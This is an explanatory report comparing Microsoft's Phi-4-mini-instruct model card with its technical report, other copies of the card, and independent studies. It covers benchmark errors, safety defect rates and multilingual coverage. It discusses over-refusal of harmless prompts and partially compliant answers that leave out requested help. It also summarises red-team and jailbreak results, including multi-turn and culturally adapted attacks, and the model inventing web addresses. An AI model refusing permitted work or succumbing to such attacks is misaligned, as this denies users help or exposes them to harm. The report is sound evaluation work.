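# Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct Model Card (February 2025)

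## What the card is and which document to use for which fact

Phi-4-mini-instruct, or Phi-4-mini for short, is a small language model that Microsoft released in February 2025. Anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and train it further. Like most published models, it comes with a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and how it was built, reports test results, and explains what it is suited to and where it tends to fail. In its launch post, *Empowering innovation* (2025), Microsoft pointed readers to the card for "recommended uses and limitations".

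The company that built a model also writes its model card, choosing which tests to report and how to word the findings, so it makes sense to compare the card with other sources. For Phi-4-mini, those are two other versions of the card, the launch post, a technical report, an older paper on safety training and a questionnaire about training data. They mostly agree, but they differ in a few places, where it matters which one a reader uses.

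The main version is Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models. "The card" without a qualifier means this version.

### The model in brief

Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. It reads and writes text; a larger related model, Phi-4-multimodal, also handles images and speech. Phi-4-mini can take in 128K tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one). Microsoft trained it on 5 trillion tokens between November and December 2024, using public data that stops at June 2024, and released it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The card lists 23 supported languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Danish, Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish, Czech, Polish, Hungarian, Russian, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese,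 Korean and Thai.

Microsoft intends the model for devices with little memory or computing power, for applications that need fast responses, and for reasoning, especially in mathematics and logic. The weights, the files that hold the parameters, take up about 7.7 gigabytes. Microsoft acknowledges that the model is too small to store much factual knowledge and will get facts wrong. Its developers removed some facts from the training data, such as the result of a particular Premier League match, to leave more room for reasoning. They suggest pairing the model with a search engine.

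### The card from top to bottom

The card opens with a summary paragraph and a set of links. Next come the intended uses, a caution that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the model for every purpose, and a statement that nothing in the card changes the licence, so the card's advice is not binding. Short release notes then list changes from the earlier Phi-3 series: a new architecture, a larger vocabulary, and better training for following instructions and for function calling, in which the model requests that an outside program run a named function.

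The next section covers model quality, with a table that compares Phi-4-mini with ten other models on 17 benchmarks. The card then gives the prompt formats that the model expects and sample code for running it. A long section headed "Responsible AI Considerations" lists seven known limitations and five areas that developers should consider before deployment. The training facts come after that section.

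The safety evaluation comes next, well down the page. It is one paragraph, with no figures, covering the automated tests and the red team, the testers who deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. Hardware, licence and trademark notes follow, then an appendix on benchmark methods and a link to the data summary.

The appendix describes how Microsoft prompted the models it tested. Microsoft sometimes gave a model a different system message (the standing instructions that precede a user's prompt) when the model refused to answer or broke the answer format, and it dropped the worked examples from a prompt where they made a model do worse. Otherwise it used the same worked examples for every model and did not change the question format. The scores should therefore compare reasonably well with each other, but less well with scores others obtained using different prompts. The appendix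 also names several safety tests, including ToxiGen for hate speech and XSTest for exaggerated caution, but the card has no scores for them.

### Edits since release, and where the model is available now

Microsoft uploaded the model files to Hugging Face around 19 February 2025, a week before the launch, according to the commit log. By early November 2025, Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* repository had 19 commits (recorded changes). The weights had not changed since the upload. A sample fine-tuning script had changed around March 2025, and the card had changed around May in a commit labelled "Update urls".

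That label suggests the edit updated links rather than findings. The card has changed at least once since then, because it now ends with a link to a data summary dated 10 December 2025, which is not in the November file listing. If these edits were what they appear to be, the card's safety findings are no newer than May 2025. Because the weights did not change, anyone who tested the model in the spring of 2025 tested the same model that people were downloading in November.

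The model remains in use, with 500,294 downloads counted by Hugging Face in the month before 21 August 2026. In late October 2026, Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* page in the catalog of Azure, its cloud service, listed the model as version 1 and "Generally available".

### The documents around the card

The launch post links to the Azure page as the model's card, so many readers will arrive there first. That page contains much less information than the Hugging Face card. It repeats the warning about factual knowledge and adds one limit that the Hugging Face card lacks, a maximum of 4,096 output tokens, but its overview contains no safety results. Anyone deploying through Azure would benefit from reading the Hugging Face card as well.

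NVIDIA also offers the model, and its documentation (NVIDIA, 2025) contains a longer copy of the card, with six more benchmarks and a "Safety Approach" section that is missing from Microsoft's version. According to that section, the safety training combined supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training guided by people's ratings). Microsoft's card mentions only the first two. The developers used English datasets and extended them to other languages by machine translation.

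Some of NVIDIA's copy looks like an earlier draft. It describes "initial insights" from the red team, including that the models were sometimes mistaken about which company had made them, and it lacks the card's list of languages that the red team tested. The hardware figures also differ. NVIDIA's copy lists 1,024 A100 processors for 14 days (14,336 processor-days), while the card lists 512 for 21 days (10,752 processor-days). NVIDIA's copy also carelessly gives the model version as "Phi-3.5-Mini v1.0". The same text in NVIDIA's catalog, *phi-4-mini-instruct* (2025), has an update date of 22 May 2025 and cites the Hugging Face card as its reference, so the card is the better source where the two differ. NVIDIA also attaches its own terms to the hosted trial service, on top of the MIT licence.

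The launch post of 26 February 2025 adds prices, customer examples and the red team's methods, including a claim about languages that goes further than the card. The prices need checking before anyone budgets on them, because Microsoft lists 1,000 input tokens at $0.00075 in one table and $0.000075 in another. The smaller figure is close to the price of Phi-4-multimodal, and the larger one would make input more expensive than output, so the larger figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

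The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, which Microsoft published in March 2025, is the document to use for numbers. It describes the network's design in detail and includes a fuller set of benchmarks, nine coding tests and the safety figures that the card leaves out. It also covers Phi-4-multimodal and an experimental version of Phi-4-mini with extra training in reasoning, so readers need to check which model each score belongs to.

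Microsoft refers readers of the card to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (July 2024) for the method of safety training. The paper describes a "break-fix" cycle in which developers train several candidate models on different mixes of safety data, evaluate them, shortlist the best and give one to a red team. In the next round of training, they try to fix the problems the red team found. The researchers found that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning usually can. The paper explains the method but contains no results for Phi-4-mini, because it came out months before Microsoft trained that model.

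The last document is the data summary of December 2025, a short questionnaire about training data. It is the least reliable of the set.

| Fact needed | Document to use |
|---|---|
| Languages, context length, licence, training dates | The card |
| Benchmark scores and comparisons with other models | *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* |
| Rates of harmful output | *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* |
| What the red team tested and found | The card |
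| How the safety training works | *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, with the technical report for later changes |
| Status and output limit on Azure | The Azure page |
| Contents of the training data | The card and the technical report |

Two of these choices need a defence, because the documents contradict each other.

### Why the data summary is a poor guide to the training data

A copy of the summary survives in another Hugging Face user's duplicate of the repository. In it, Microsoft (2025) gives one set of answers for three models: Phi-4-mini-instruct, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. But the description of the data names only Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Microsoft writes that it trained this model only on synthetic mathematics generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model from a Chinese company. The set had over a million problems with eight attempted solutions to each,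 and the developers kept only the solutions they could verify as correct.

This would be badly wrong as a description of Phi-4-mini. The card describes training data made up of filtered web documents, educational material, code, synthetic "textbook-like" text and chat examples. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* also states that Microsoft used its synthetic reasoning data only for the experimental reasoning model, not for the released Phi-4-mini.

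The summary's dates don't match the card's either. The summary lists 29 April 2025 as the release date and February 2025 as the date of both the last data collection and the first use of the data in training. By the card's dates, Phi-4-mini finished training in December 2024, and it was public by the end of February 2025. The summary's data size, "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", includes the card's 5 trillion, but the range is too wide to confirm a match.

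Most likely, somebody filled in the form for the reasoning model and then added the other two names. Microsoft's separate summary for Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft, 2025) supports this. That model is built on Phi-4-mini, and its summary has the expected mixture of filtered documents, code and synthetic text, with collection ending in June 2024 and first use in December 2024. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the similar file for the larger Phi-4 model a D for transparency and an F for usefulness in its evaluation *Phi-4* (2026).

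### Why 30.4 is probably the right GPQA score

GPQA is a test of very hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Phi-4-mini's score is 25.2 in the card and 30.4 in the technical report. The gap matters because each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25, and by the card's figure the model does no better than chance.

The first six scores in each document's GPQA row are these:

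| | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card | 25.2 | 26.6 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 30.6 |
| *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* | 30.4 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 30.6 |

The card's first three figures are the technical report's second, third and fourth. It looks as if somebody left out the 30.4 while copying the row and the next figures shifted one column to the left, which would have given Phi-4-mini its predecessor's score. This is an inference from an imperfect pattern, since the card's 23.4 doesn't appear in the technical report's row.

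The card's overall score of 63.5 seems to come from a longer list of tests than its table shows, and from the higher GPQA score of 30.4. The 17 scores in the card's table average 65.4. NVIDIA gives the same overall score under a table of 23 tests, with GPQA at 30.4, and those 23 scores do average 63.5. With GPQA at 25.2, they would average 63.2.

The technical report gives a different average, 64.9, because it covers 22 of NVIDIA's 23 tests. It leaves out Arena Hard, a test of open-ended answers on which Phi-4-mini scored only 32.8. Both averages describe the same model, and the technical report's is higher because it excludes that low score, not because the model improved.

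The card also has errors outside the GPQA row. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, it lists Llama-3.2-3B at 77.2, but in the technical report that is Ministral-3B's score and Llama's is 69.0. The row for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, has a similar error. Phi-4-mini's scores in those two rows match across the documents, but the comparisons with its rivals do not, so those should come from the technical report. NVIDIA's copy is not a good substitute because part of its Phi-3.5-mini column has shifted down a row. It therefore shows an implausible GPQA score of 77.7 for that model, which is actually its score on the reading test BoolQ.

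The technical report contains a third GPQA score for Phi-4-mini, 36.9. This score is for GPQA Diamond, a smaller selection of the questions, so it is comparable only with other Diamond scores.

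## How the safety summary compares with the technical report's figures

In the card's safety paragraph, Microsoft writes that safety post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, "had a positive impact across multiple languages and risk categories". It cites the model's refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks as evidence, but gives no figures for either. A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request that gets a model to comply with something it was trained to refuse.

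The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives the safety figures in section 5, under "Text safety". Three of the four tables there cover English: one for harmful output, one for harmful output when the tester adds a jailbreak, and one for refusals.

These figures support most of what the card claims about English. They do not isolate the effect of safety post-training, because Microsoft compares Phi-4-mini only with other finished models. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model before and after the training. The closest published example of such a test is for the older Phi-3 series.

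### How Microsoft trained the model to refuse

The method is the "break-fix" cycle from *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, which has five stages:

1. The developers collect safety data. They take public datasets, improve them (for example, by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers) and add their own examples aimed at problems the red team has reported.
2. They train the model on a mixture of safety examples and ordinary ones, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimization.
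3. They test candidate models for safety and for general quality, to catch safety training that makes ordinary answers worse.
4. The red team, which works independently of them, attacks the best candidates.
5. They list the weaknesses and start again with new data.

Microsoft tested the Phi-3 models on red-team prompts before and after several rounds of this cycle, and harmful content fell by 75% on average. That is good evidence that the method works, but the figure may overstate the improvement because the red team's findings shaped the training data, which may have targeted some of the same prompts.

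Microsoft describes its safety approach for Phi-4-mini as "almost identical" to the earlier one. The main addition was safety data that GPT-4o-mini translated into the languages Microsoft calls Tier 1. A red team again examined the model during training, and the developers built extra datasets from the team's feedback. They also replaced the old test for harmful content with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK, a newer tool that produced most of the figures below.

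### How the automated test works

The test uses GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI. According to Microsoft's transparency note on the tool, one GPT-4o model simulates a user trying to draw out harmful content, and a second labels the replies. For Phi-4-mini, the labels covered violence, sexual content, self-harm and hateful content. The defect rate is the share of replies that the second model labeled harmful.

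Whether a reply counts as harmful depends on a severity cut-off. Microsoft's documentation for the tool describes a scale from 0 to 7 with four bands: very low (0–1), low (2–3), medium (4–5) and high (6–7). By default, a reply passes if it scores 3 or less, so only medium and high severity count as defects. For instance, a story that mentions violence without graphic detail or glorification would pass, but a reply that threatens violence would fail. The technical report doesn't give the cut-off used for Phi-4-mini, but the default is the most likely.

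The cut-off also makes it risky to compare these rates with older ones. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* counted a jailbreak reply as a defect if its severity was 1 or higher, and reported a rate of 11.9% for Phi-3.5-mini. The same model's rate is 7.5% in the newer test, which used different prompts and scoring.

The judge's labels are also sometimes wrong. Microsoft compared them with those of human reviewers on 500 English texts for each type of risk. The judge and the reviewers often agreed closely on self-harm and sexual content, and less often on violence and hate, partly because they used different guidelines. Every text was a single exchange, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how well the judge labels the longer conversations the tool can also simulate.

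The tests are narrower than their category names. The hate test includes some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but none defined by religion, disability or sexuality. If that was also true in early 2025, Phi-4-mini's score for hateful content doesn't cover hate against those groups. The attacker and the judge are versions of the same model, so they may miss the same problems.

### The English results

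The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives these defect rates for English, first for plain adversarial conversations and then for the same test with known jailbreaks placed before the simulated user's prompts:

| | Phi-4-mini | With jailbreaks | Phi-3.5-mini | With jailbreaks | GPT-4o-mini | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 6% | 2% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Sexual content | 6% | 1% | 7% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
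| Self-harm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful content | 3% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Average | 3.75% | 1.25% | 4% | 7.5% | 4.25% | 5.25% |

Without jailbreaks, the models have similar results. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, average 5% and 4.25%. Microsoft also describes the results as on par, and says Phi-4-mini's are similar to Phi-3.5-mini's because the two were trained similarly. The results differ more with jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B rises to 8% and Qwen2.5-3B to 14%, while Phi-4-mini falls to 1.25%.

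The safety section gives no sample size for any of these rates, so readers can't calculate how precise they are. If Microsoft collected 100 responses in each category, for example, a rate of 6% would mean six harmful replies, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) of 2.8% to 12.5%. Even the 0% rate for self-harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The average of 3.75% would have an interval of 2.3% to 6.1%, which includes the averages of all the other models.

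The real sample may well have been larger. A 2024 version of Microsoft's instructions, *Generate adversarial simulations for safety evaluation*, lists a limit of 1,384 simulations for question answering. With 1,000 responses, the interval around 6% would shrink to between 4.7% and 7.6%, which is still too wide to distinguish Phi-4-mini's 6% for violence from Phi-3.5-mini's 7%.

The difference between the models is more reliable with jailbreaks. If each category had 100 responses, Phi-4-mini would have produced 5 harmful replies out of 400, compared with 21 for GPT-4o-mini and 30 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone would produce gaps that large less than 1% of the time, although the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than this calculation implies because replies from the same conversation resemble each other. A developer can therefore treat the results without jailbreaks as a tie and the jailbreak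 results as a real advantage for Phi-4-mini, at least against the jailbreaks Microsoft used.

### Does the model detect jailbreaks?

Oddly, adding a jailbreak lowered Phi-4-mini's defect rate from 3.75% to 1.25%. Microsoft's explanation, based on this drop, is that the model seems to detect the jailbreak and then becomes even less likely to comply. On the assumed sample, harmful replies would have fallen from 15 to 5, a drop that chance would produce only a few times in a hundred.

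An independent test found the same pattern. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 small models on 70 harmful questions in 14 risk categories, asked first directly and then with a range of attacks. Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the questions when they were asked directly, but only 3.4% when they were asked with human-written jailbreaks. Phi-3.5-mini's rate rose from 20% to 28%. The drop is therefore probably real and new to Phi-4-mini.

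It is less clear whether "detection" is the right word for this. A defect rate counts harmful replies, not refusals, so a model that loses track of a long, convoluted prompt and answers off the point also scores well. Wang and colleagues found that several weaker model families often responded to complex attacks with replies that had little to do with the question. This explanation is less likely for Phi-4-mini, which follows instructions much better than its predecessor (70.1 against 50.6 on the IFEval benchmark). The technical report has no test that puts harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, which would be one way to settle the matter. If the model refused those requests too, it would be reacting to the wording of the jailbreak.

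Even if the model does recognise jailbreaks, it may recognise only familiar ones. Microsoft's red team used public jailbreaks on the Phi-3 models, and the developers turned its findings into training data, so Phi-4-mini may well have learned from similar examples. A low defect rate on known jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that the model would resist new ones, though it is good evidence that it resists prompts copied from the internet.

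The other attacks in the independent test show how large the difference can be. These are the shares of attempts that produced harmful answers:

| | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| Known jailbreaks written by people | 3.4% | 28.0% |
| Attack spread over several turns | 54.3% | 41.4% |
| The attack that worked best on Phi-4-mini | 58.6% | 45.7% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 27.5% | 36.1% |

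Phi-4-mini's average is the third lowest of the 59 models, so it is hard to jailbreak compared with other small models. It improves on Phi-3.5-mini overall but did worse on the two strongest attacks in the table, although with 70 questions a gap of 13 points could be chance. The attack that worked best requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download. The multi-turn attack requires only a conversation, and the card includes a warning about that weakness.

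The 14.3% for direct requests does not correct Microsoft's 3.75%, because Wang and colleagues also asked about other subjects, including fraud, malware and financial advice, and used a different model as judge. They also found that small models' harmful answers tend to be less coherent and less detailed than those of large models, so a successful attack does not always produce something an attacker could use.

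### How often the model refuses harmless requests

A model could get a perfect defect rate by refusing everything. Microsoft used a public test called XSTest to check for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The test pairs harmful questions, such as how to kill a neighbour, with harmless ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

Microsoft reports that Phi-4-mini refused 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 20.8% of the harmless ones. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts, but *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* does: 200 harmful and 250 harmless. The percentages fit, since every one of them works out to a whole number of prompts:

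| | Harmful prompts refused (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 187 | 52 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 174 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 185 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 184 | 64 |

For Phi-4-mini, the 95% confidence interval is 89.2% to 96.2% for harmful prompts and 16.2% to 26.3% for harmless ones. Most of the differences between models are too small to rule out chance. On harmful prompts, Phi-4-mini is ahead of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B by two or three prompts. On harmless prompts, Llama-3.2-3B looks better than Phi-4-mini by 13 prompts, but the interval for that difference runs from about 12 percentage points in Llama's favour to 1.5 points against it. The 12-prompt difference between Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-3B could also be chance.

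Only the lead over Phi-3.5-mini on harmful prompts stands out, at 6.5 points with an interval of roughly 1 to 12. That result would be borderline on its own, but it continues a trend. In Microsoft's earlier tests, the original Phi-3-mini refused 150 of the harmful prompts and 58 of the harmless ones. Two generations later, refusals of harmful prompts had risen to 187, while refusals of harmless ones had fallen slightly. This is a real gain, because models that refused more harmful prompts in the Phi-3 tests had usually refused more harmless ones too. It is also the best published support for the card's claims about refusal rates, although much besides safety training changed between the models.

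XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately worded to look alarming, so a refusal rate of 20.8% doesn't mean that the model will refuse one in five ordinary requests. The rate matters most for applications where such wording is normal, such as programming, medicine or crime fiction.

In an independent study, *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models, including Phi-4-mini, on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. Across a fixed set of models, the average refusal rate was about 40% on these prompts and 12% on XSTest's, which makes *FalseReject* the harder test. *FalseReject* also separates outright refusals from "safe partial compliance", in which a model raises a safety concern but still gives some help. Phi-4-mini refused less often than GPT-4.5 and o1, two much stronger OpenAI models. However, partial compliance made up roughly 30–40% of the replies from the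 Phi-4 models, compared with less than 15% for models such as GPT-4o. A developer who counts only refusals could therefore miss cautious answers that leave out part of what the user asked for, which are a more common problem.

### Risks with no published result

Besides XSTest, the card's appendix lists ToxiGen and DecodingTrust, which covers areas including stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness. The technical report doesn't give Phi-4-mini's scores on these two tests either. The scores in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* are for earlier models, so they don't show how Phi-4-mini performs. Both tests are also narrower than their names suggest, because Microsoft's versions mostly measure how well a model recognises a problem in a prompt rather than whether it avoids producing one.

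Two of the older paper's measures are also missing. For the Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models, Microsoft reported how far answers strayed from the source text in the prompt, and how often the models reproduced protected material such as copyrighted text. Phi-3.5-mini had a defect rate of 24.3% for protected material, far above its rates for harmful content. Microsoft writes that it evaluated Phi-4-mini largely as the older paper describes, so it may have run these tests, but it published no results. Those results would help developers who want the model to summarise documents or write for publication.

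There is also no published test of whether Phi-4-mini could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Microsoft's policy for such dangers, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), came out in the same month as the model but almost certainly did not require a test here. It covers models that Microsoft intends to surpass the most capable ones available, models that it expects may do so, and any model whose main training run used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. For 3.8 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, almost 900 times below the threshold.

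Models outside the screening fall under the AI governance programme that Microsoft applies to everything it develops. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as revised in February 2026, still relies on an initial screening of this kind. The exemption is sensible for Phi-4-mini, because a model that does little better than chance on GPQA's expert-level science questions is unlikely to give much expert help with a weapon. But this is an inference from the model's general ability, and the card is not evidence that Microsoft tested for these dangers.

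## Which languages were tested and what the red team found

Most of the published safety figures are for English, but the card lists 22 other supported languages. To find out how much evidence there is for one of them, a developer can check three things in order:

1. whether the card lists the language as supported
2. how well the model performs in it
3. which safety tests Microsoft has reported for it

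Checking whether a language is on the supported list takes seconds, but being listed is only weak assurance that the model handles it well. NVIDIA's copy of the card repeats the same 23 languages under the heading "Languages in training data", so "supported" probably means only that the training data included the language. A language missing from the list, such as Hindi or Vietnamese, fails this first check, and anyone who wants to use it has to test it from scratch. The card also warns that the model may do worse in varieties of English that appear less often in its training data than standard American English does.

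### How well the model performs outside English

Microsoft writes in the card that Phi-4-mini is similar to "much larger models" in multilingual understanding and reasoning. The table above that claim includes two multilingual benchmarks, Multilingual MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MGSM, which has school mathematics problems. The scores below come from the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, except those for GPT-4o-mini, which come from the card. The third column shows the drop in score from English MMLU to Multilingual MMLU.

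| | MMLU (English) | Multilingual MMLU | Drop | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 49.3 | 18.0 | 63.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.5 | 55.4 | 10.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.0 | 55.9 | 9.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 64.4 | 8.2 | 64.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 63.0 | 53.7 | 9.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 56.2 | 11.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 65.0 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 71.3 | 63.8 | 7.5 | 75.1 |
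| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 | 81.7 |

The claim is fair for mathematics, since Phi-4-mini beats all three 8-billion-parameter models on MGSM and almost matches Qwen2.5-7B. But the claim is wrong for general knowledge, because Phi-4-mini scores below every larger model and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on Multilingual MMLU. Its score also drops more than that of any other model in the card's table when the questions are not in English.

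Phi-4-mini even scores lower than its predecessor, Phi-3.5-mini, on Multilingual MMLU. The gap is either 2.5 or 6.1 points, because the card lists Phi-3.5-mini's score as 51.8 instead of 55.4. The card's MGSM score for Phi-3.5-mini, 49.6, looks like another copying error, since the technical report lists that score for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini's improvement on MGSM is large by either figure.

The technical report explains, as the card does not, that Microsoft emphasized code more when it trained Phi-4-mini, which reduced the share of multilingual data and made the model worse in languages other than English. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since the model scored slightly higher than its predecessor on English MMLU but lower on the multilingual version. Mathematics probably suffered less because the model only needs to understand a short question before doing the same calculation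 as in English. The larger vocabulary that the card's release notes mention "for multilingual support" mainly reduces the computation needed, by splitting non-English text into fewer tokens. It does not replace the missing training data.

Both benchmark scores are averages, so developers can learn little from them about any one language. The closest thing to a breakdown is a speech test of Phi-4-multimodal, which is built on Phi-4-mini. Microsoft read MMLU questions aloud to it in eight languages. It answered 54% correctly in English, 42% in Spanish, 40% in German, 39% in French, 35% in Italian and Chinese, 34% in Portuguese and 30% in Japanese. Guessing would give about 25%. Some of the errors must come from mishearing the questions, so written scores should be higher, but the order of the languages is a useful hint.

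Microsoft suggests in its launch post that a financial company could use Phi-4-mini to translate regulatory documents and client messages, but there are no published translation scores for the model. Anyone considering this use should have a fluent speaker check a sample first.

### Harmful output by language

Microsoft repeated its automated test for harmful content in the eight languages it calls Tier 1. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives one defect rate (the share of replies judged harmful) for each language, averaged over the four categories of harm:

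| | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.25% | 6.25% | 3.75% | 4.25% |
| Spanish | 3% | 6.25% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| German | 3.25% | 6.75% | 3.75% | 4.5% |
| French | 3.25% | 6% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| English | 3.75% | 4% | 4.25% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 4.5% | 6% | 5.25% | 4.25% |
| Japanese | 5% | 6.75% | 3% | 5.75% |
| Chinese | 6.25% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 4.75% |

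Phi-4-mini does better than Phi-3.5-mini in every language. The difference in English is tiny, but the average across the other seven languages falls from 6.6% to 3.9%. A fall that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance, even if Microsoft collected only 400 responses per language. One would also expect an improvement in these languages, because Microsoft's main change to the safety training was to add data in them. This improvement is the best published support for the card's claim that safety training helped "across multiple languages", although the two models differ in many other ways.

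Phi-4-mini has higher failure rates than GPT-4o-mini in Chinese and Japanese, and lower rates in the other six languages. With 400 responses per language, chance alone would produce a combined gap this large in Chinese and Japanese about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports a similar weakness in an earlier Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini. Tested on about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, it refused 86–88% in French, German and Spanish, but 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Mistral-Nemo, a larger model from another company, showed a similar drop, so the cause may partly be the test itself, or how developers generally train models in these two languages.

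The low rates for Italian and Spanish do not show that the model is safer in those languages than in English, because the differences are small and the judge, GPT-4o, may miss harm more often in other languages. Microsoft's published comparison of the judge with human reviewers used only English texts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a test of Llama-3.1-8B, has the same problem. Its 24% rate of unsafe replies in Yoruba is based on six replies that a model labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked.

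A single average also hides how the rate varies between categories of harm. If the model produced almost no harmful replies about self-harm in Chinese, as it did in English, its Chinese average for the other three categories would be over 8%. The technical report has no jailbreak or over-refusal figures outside English, so a developer can't tell whether a low rate of harmful replies in Italian comes with more refusals of harmless requests.

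### What machine translation can miss

Microsoft used GPT-4o-mini both to translate the English safety data and to verify the translations. This is cheap and covers the same harms in each language. Microsoft also did more than many developers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they cover only a handful of languages with plenty of digital text.

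Translation changes an example's language but not its subject, which limits what the model can learn from it. A hateful prompt about an ethnic group in the United States is still about that group after GPT-4o-mini translates it into Japanese, so it doesn't teach the model the coded insults that Japanese speakers use, or the local rumours and historical disputes that people use to stir up hatred. Translation can also turn slang into neutral wording, and a model that checks its own translations may miss its mistakes.

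The defect rates from the automated tests measure how the model handles attacks that GPT-4o generates, which may not be the ones a hostile native speaker would try. The only published evidence on native speakers' attacks comes from the red team.

### What the red team tested and found

According to Microsoft's card, the red team tested Phi-4-mini in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Russian. It looked at hate speech and bias, violent crimes, specialised advice (presumably in fields such as law and medicine) and election information. Only the hate speech and violent crime categories overlap much with the automated test. For languages other than English, there is therefore no reported red-team work on sexual content or self-harm, and no automated result for bad advice or election falsehoods.

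The main finding was that the model resists jailbreaks across languages but can produce harmful output when attack prompts are written for a particular language and draw on its cultural context. One would expect this weakness from translated training data. The red team's earlier work on Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model in the previous series, had a different result. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, fluent speakers tested that model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. They got harmful content from it with role-play over several turns, including in scenarios specific to Dutch and Chinese culture, but the model produced similar content in English. The cultural setting apparently made less difference there than with Phi-4-mini, either because the models differ or because the testers had become better at writing such prompts.

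The effect of cultural prompts varies by model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared harmful prompts in English, direct translations and versions adapted to the local culture. Adapting the prompts made attacks less successful against five of seven leading models on one set of prompts and six of seven on another, but more successful against two open models, Apertus-8B and a version of Olmo. It also found that a model's English results did not predict its safety in other languages. The red team's finding is therefore evidence about Phi-4-mini in particular, and a developer should take it seriously even if another model passed a similar test.

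The red team also found that the model may be more vulnerable to long jailbreaks spread over several turns, in English and in other languages. The independent English test by Wang and colleagues supports this, since their multi-turn attack succeeded more than half the time.

The red team also found that Phi-4-mini sometimes invented function names or web addresses when it used function calling. An invented function name will usually just cause an error, but an invented address can do more harm because a user may follow it to a site owned by a stranger. Phi-4-mini scores 70.3 on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, behind Qwen2.5-3B at 74.2 and Llama-3.2-3B at 78.6.

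Microsoft reports these weaknesses but not how often they appeared in testing. The card omits the number of prompts, the share that succeeded, any example of a cultural attack, and the languages in which such attacks worked.

### Coverage of the 23 supported languages

Putting the two kinds of test together gives this picture:

| Languages | Translated safety data | Automated test | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|
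| English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese (5) | Yes (English is the original) | Yes | Yes |
| German, French, Italian (3) | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Arabic, Thai, Russian (3) | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Dutch, Danish, Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish, Czech, Polish, Hungarian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Turkish, Korean (12) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The three checks show that Spanish is supported, with middling performance, a defect rate of 3% and some red-teaming. They show nothing about Korean except that it is supported.

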